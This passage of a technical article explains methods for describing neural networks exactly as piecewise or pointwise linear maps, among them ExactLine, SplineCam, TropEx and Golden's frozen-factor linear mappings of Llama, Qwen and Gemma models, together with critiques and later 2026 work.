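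$$\alpha = \frac{q}{q - r}$$

of the distance. ExactLine computes this fraction for every neuron, keeps the ones between 0 and 1, and sorts them. Between two neighbouring switching points the first layer is linear, so its outputs also follow a straight line. The algorithm can then treat each segment the same way for the second layer, and so on.

Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) in the three-neuron network, the weighted sum of $h_2$ goes from −2 to 1, so $h_2$ switches on two-thirds of the way along, at (2, 0). This splits the line into two segments. On the first, the weighted sum of $h_3$ goes from −1 to 1, so $h_3$ switches on halfway, at (1, 0). On the second, it goes from 1 to 4 and nothing switches. The line therefore has three segments, which meet at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$.

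This gives exact answers to "what if" questions that a single local classifier can get wrong. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, a small network computes a loan approval score and an extra premium from a person's age and income. If someone earns $30,000 at age 20 and their income rises steadily to $50,000 at age 30, the approval score stays at zero until they are about 23 years and 4 months old. The extra premium falls to zero at about 26 years and 8 months.

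In the worst case, the number of segments can grow in proportion to $d^{\,l}$ for $l$ layers of $d$ ReLUs. In practice, most neurons never switch along a given line, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The network chooses between "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The usual check was to sample positions of the intruder and plot the network's advice at each. When Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the intruder's distance in a head-on approach, they found a stretch of "strong left" that the samples had missed, inside a range that was otherwise "weak left". Using a grid of such lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards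 an intruder on the left.

An engineer would want to know this, and nobody had to inspect the network's weights to find it. So an exact description can be useful even to people who doubt that a network's weights explain its decisions. But the results are exact only on the lines, and a dangerous region of inputs could still lie between two lines of the grid. ACAS Xu also suits the method because its inputs have plain meanings. Moving the intruder further away produces another real situation, unlike blending two photographs.

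### Thousands of classifiers between two images

Integrated Gradients averages a network's gradients along a line. The gradient is constant on each of ExactLine's segments, so the average can be computed exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the exact average for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, along the line from a black image to each test photograph. They compared it with the usual approximation, which adds sample points until the features' contributions sum to roughly the right total.

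| Network | Average segments on the line | Error of the usual approximation | Samples needed for 5% error | The same, with the trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The total can be nearly right even when the individual contributions are far off. However, a few hundred gradients were usually enough to summarise thousands of local classifiers to within 5%, although these averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. An approximation is good enough for this purpose, but an exact method was needed to determine how many samples it requires.

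They also followed much shorter lines, from an image to an adversarial example, which is a copy that the network misclassifies although the change is too small for a person to notice. The lines crossed many segments, and the gradients along them differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. This conflicts with a well-known explanation of why the standard way of making adversarial examples works. The method moves every pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and the explanation is that networks are nearly linear around an image, so the effects of these steps add up.

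This is direct evidence of how fast explanations change near real images, and it counts against using one local classifier to describe an image's surroundings. However, the direction of the step was not typical, since on CIFAR-10 it crossed nearly twice as many segments as a random direction did over the same distance.

Some training methods can reduce the number of segments. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method that makes classifiers robust to small changes, had about a third as many for the same change in the input. A more common form of adversarial training reduced the number by about a third on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST.

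### Drawing the regions on a slice

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from a line to a flat, two-dimensional slice, such as the plane through three images. The boundaries of first-layer neurons cross the slice as straight lines. SplineCam finds every point where these lines meet, traces the polygons between them, and computes the local weights in each polygon. With these weights, the boundary of each second-layer neuron is a straight line within the polygon, so SplineCam can cut the polygon again. After repeating this through the last hidden layer, it draws the line where two classes are tied in each polygon, and these pieces join to form the decision boundary.

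| Network | Regions found in the slice | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs | 132,569 | 134 seconds |
| Convolutional network that separates two kinds of cat, three slices | 60,455 to 119,895 | 5 to 14 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes |

The counts depend on the area of each slice, so they don't show which network has more regions overall. Within the same slice, a convolutional network had far more regions than a fully connected one of similar size. On Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional network had 28,222 regions and the fully connected one had 1,364, even though the convolutional network had slightly fewer parameters. It had more regions because a convolutional layer adds a boundary for each position where it applies its weights.

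SplineCam also shows what inputs on the decision boundary look like. On the boundary between tops and trousers, Humayun and colleagues found ambiguous images with attributes of both, as one would hope. On the boundary between the digits 2 and 3, some images clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place. A list of weights would not have shown this so easily, because it takes a person to recognise that these images should not score equally as a 2 and a 3.

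A planar slice, however, leaves out most of the input space, so the nearest point on the decision boundary will usually lie off the plane. Even in the three-neuron network, the boundary is 2.33 from (0, 0) along the line $x_2 = 0$, while the nearest boundary point is 2.12 away in another direction. The difference is small with two inputs, but for a Fashion-MNIST image, a plane misses 782 of the 784 independent directions. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) describes a tool for other low-dimensional subsets of the input space, but *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still lists extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as future research.

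Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the regions around an image. They took 20 randomly oriented slices through each of five images. The average region area varied 13 to 30 times less from slice to slice than individual areas varied within a slice. But an average over many regions always varies less than the regions themselves, so this comparison is weak evidence. It also does not show where the decision boundary lies.

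The pictures of VGG networks are exact for modified versions of the networks, not for the standard designs. SplineCam can handle max pooling in principle, but for simplicity the researchers replaced the max-pooling layers with average pooling and with convolutions that skip positions.

### Extracting linear terms

One can also study the linear functions without drawing where each one applies. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that a ReLU network with integer weights equals $F - G$, where $F$ and $G are each a maximum of linear functions. Piwek and colleagues used this form to count pieces of the boundary. The local classifier at an input is the largest term in $F$ minus the largest term in $G$. For $|x| - 1$ at $x = 2$, those terms are $x$ and 1, so the local classifier is $x - 1$.

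*TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) presents an algorithm, inspired by this algebra, that extracts linear terms for the data a user supplies. Earlier work had mostly counted regions, so Trimmel and colleagues studied what information the coefficients hold. They found significant differences in how convolutional and fully connected networks use their regions to generalise to new data.

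OpenBox and TropEx extract only the linear pieces that a given dataset reaches. Barua and colleagues unfairly object that both methods try to extract every piece, which is impractical for all but very small networks.

### Freezing the gates of a language model

Transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models, have three parts that are not piecewise linear. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. The activation functions are usually smooth curves.

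Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that each of these operations still has the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ is a factor that depends on the input. The method runs the model on one prompt and freezes every such factor at the value it takes there. In attention, the frozen factors are the attention weights. In normalisation, the factor is the divisor. The activation function Swish is

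$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$$

and the sigmoid is the part to freeze. ReLU fits the same pattern, with a factor of 1 or 0. In the feed-forward layers, the method therefore amounts to the closed form for $\hat W$ with a continuous range of numbers on the diagonals.

The models in question have no biases in their linear layers. Once the factors are fixed, only matrix multiplication remains, and the whole model collapses into one matrix per input token:

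$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ (the list of numbers that represents the token), and $y$ is the output embedding from which the model predicts the next token.

Golden tested this on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. In the paper's first version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the matrices rebuilt the output with a relative error of about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit and $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the published version, the errors are below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the precision rises, so it is only rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian, the table of all the output's derivatives with nothing frozen, did not come close to rebuilding the output.

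For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. An eight-token prompt therefore gives about 75 million numbers, too many for a person to read directly. Computing them took about ten seconds.

### What Golden reads from the matrices

Golden uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces ordered by size. Each piece multiplies the amount of one direction in the input by a fixed number and adds that much of another direction to the output. Across 100 short phrases, one piece usually dominated. The matrices for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B on a measure that equals 1 when there is only one piece.

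The next step is to find the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to each direction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The main output directions matched plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt.

The same analysis works layer by layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the prompt with "only", early layers gave unintelligible tokens. Words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25, and the last layers added "span", "deck" and "coast". Golden also sees places with notable bridges in the later lists, but those lists include "Saddam", "Elvis" and "metaphor" too, so this reading depends somewhat on choosing the tokens that fit it.

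Comparisons between models raise the same problem. For the phrase "Will break", Llama's second direction gave words such as "promises" and "confidentiality", while Qwen's gave "ties" and "neck" along with Chinese characters. Golden concludes that Llama represents meaning more abstractly, but only 14 of the 100 phrases fitted that description. Qwen brought in words from other languages for 38 of the phrases.

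In a last experiment, Golden computed a matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. The result shows that they contain something about the bridge, but a matrix dominated by a single piece outputs nearly the same direction for any input, so it would act much like the fixed vectors people already add to activations to steer models. The published results are pilot examples, one for each of three models.

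### Exact at a point, exact on a region

The first version's title called language models "locally linear", but the published version more accurately calls them "pointwise" linear. A single Swish unit shows the difference. At $x = 1$ the unit's sigmoid is 0.731, so freezing the sigmoid turns the unit into $0.731x$. The table compares this frozen unit with the true function and with its tangent, the straight line that has the function's value and slope at $x = 1$.

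| $x$ | Swish | Frozen at $x = 1$ | Tangent at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.66 |

The frozen version is exact at $x = 1$ but wrong once $x$ changes. Its slope is wrong even at 1, where the true slope is 0.928, because the sigmoid also rises with $x$. Within a region of a ReLU network, the same weights rebuild the score and show how it responds to small changes. Here, the frozen matrices only rebuild the output, and its slopes come from the ordinary Jacobian, which doesn't rebuild it.

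A more serious problem is that exactness at one point does not determine the weights. Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a Swish unit by a second linear function of the input. In a minimal version, $\text{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$, the input (1, 2) gives an output of 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. Golden freezes the Swish factor, which leaves weights of (0, 0.731) and attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Freezing $x_2$ and the sigmoid instead also reproduces the output exactly, but it leaves weights of (1.462, 0) and attributes the whole output to $x_1$.

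Only one linear function can match a ReLU network at every point of a region that has any volume. That uniqueness is not guaranteed for the linear descriptions of language models, so their tiny reconstruction error cannot show that the credit has gone to the right inputs. The choice of what to freeze needs a separate justification.

Because freezing holds the attention weights fixed, the matrices show what each token contributed given those weights, but not how the tokens determined them. OpenBox uses region-boundary features to explain why a particular local classifier applied, but the frozen mapping has no equivalent features.

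Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language, because a prompt consists of whole tokens and nobody needs to know what happens between two embeddings. That is a fair answer to the worry about tiny changes. But people also want to know what the model would have predicted if the prompt had said "tunnel" instead of "bridge", and each new prompt needs new matrices. No two prompts are guaranteed to share an explanation, so the method lacks the consistency that Chu and colleagues wanted.

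### Networks built for exact weights, and linear maps fitted to many inputs

One response is to return to networks that have regions. In Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), Golden and two colleagues recommend ReLU networks without biases for biological data. In such a network, the local linear weights reproduce the output without a bias term and stay the same throughout a region. On simulated genetic data with known answers, averaging these weights over all test points recovered the true effect of each gene variant. This is a better test than reproducing the output, because wrong weights could have failed it. Golden and colleagues describe the approach as replacing "an extremely difficult mathematical problem" with "a challenging data problem", since someone still has to interpret a separate linear model for each input.

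Work from 2026 on language models mostly gives up exactness to cover more inputs. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) records the input and output of one feed-forward block for every token in a text corpus, then fits one linear map that best predicts the output. Where the fit is good, the map can replace the block with almost no loss and an eighth of the parameters. The fit varies between blocks and depends on what the model has learned, not on its design. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits linear maps to 10,000 tokens and likewise finds that individual middle layers are close to linear.

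Other researchers approximate how a model responds to changes, which frozen matrices predict incorrectly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses the ordinary Jacobians of a model's layers. A few directions dominate each Jacobian, and their relative strengths are similar across prompts, which helps in planning how to steer the model. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) builds a 32-dimensional linear stand-in for GPT-2-large. Within a given context, it predicts almost perfectly how strongly adding a vector at each layer shifts the output. Across the GPT-2 family, a stand-in of fixed size matched larger models more closely than smaller ones.
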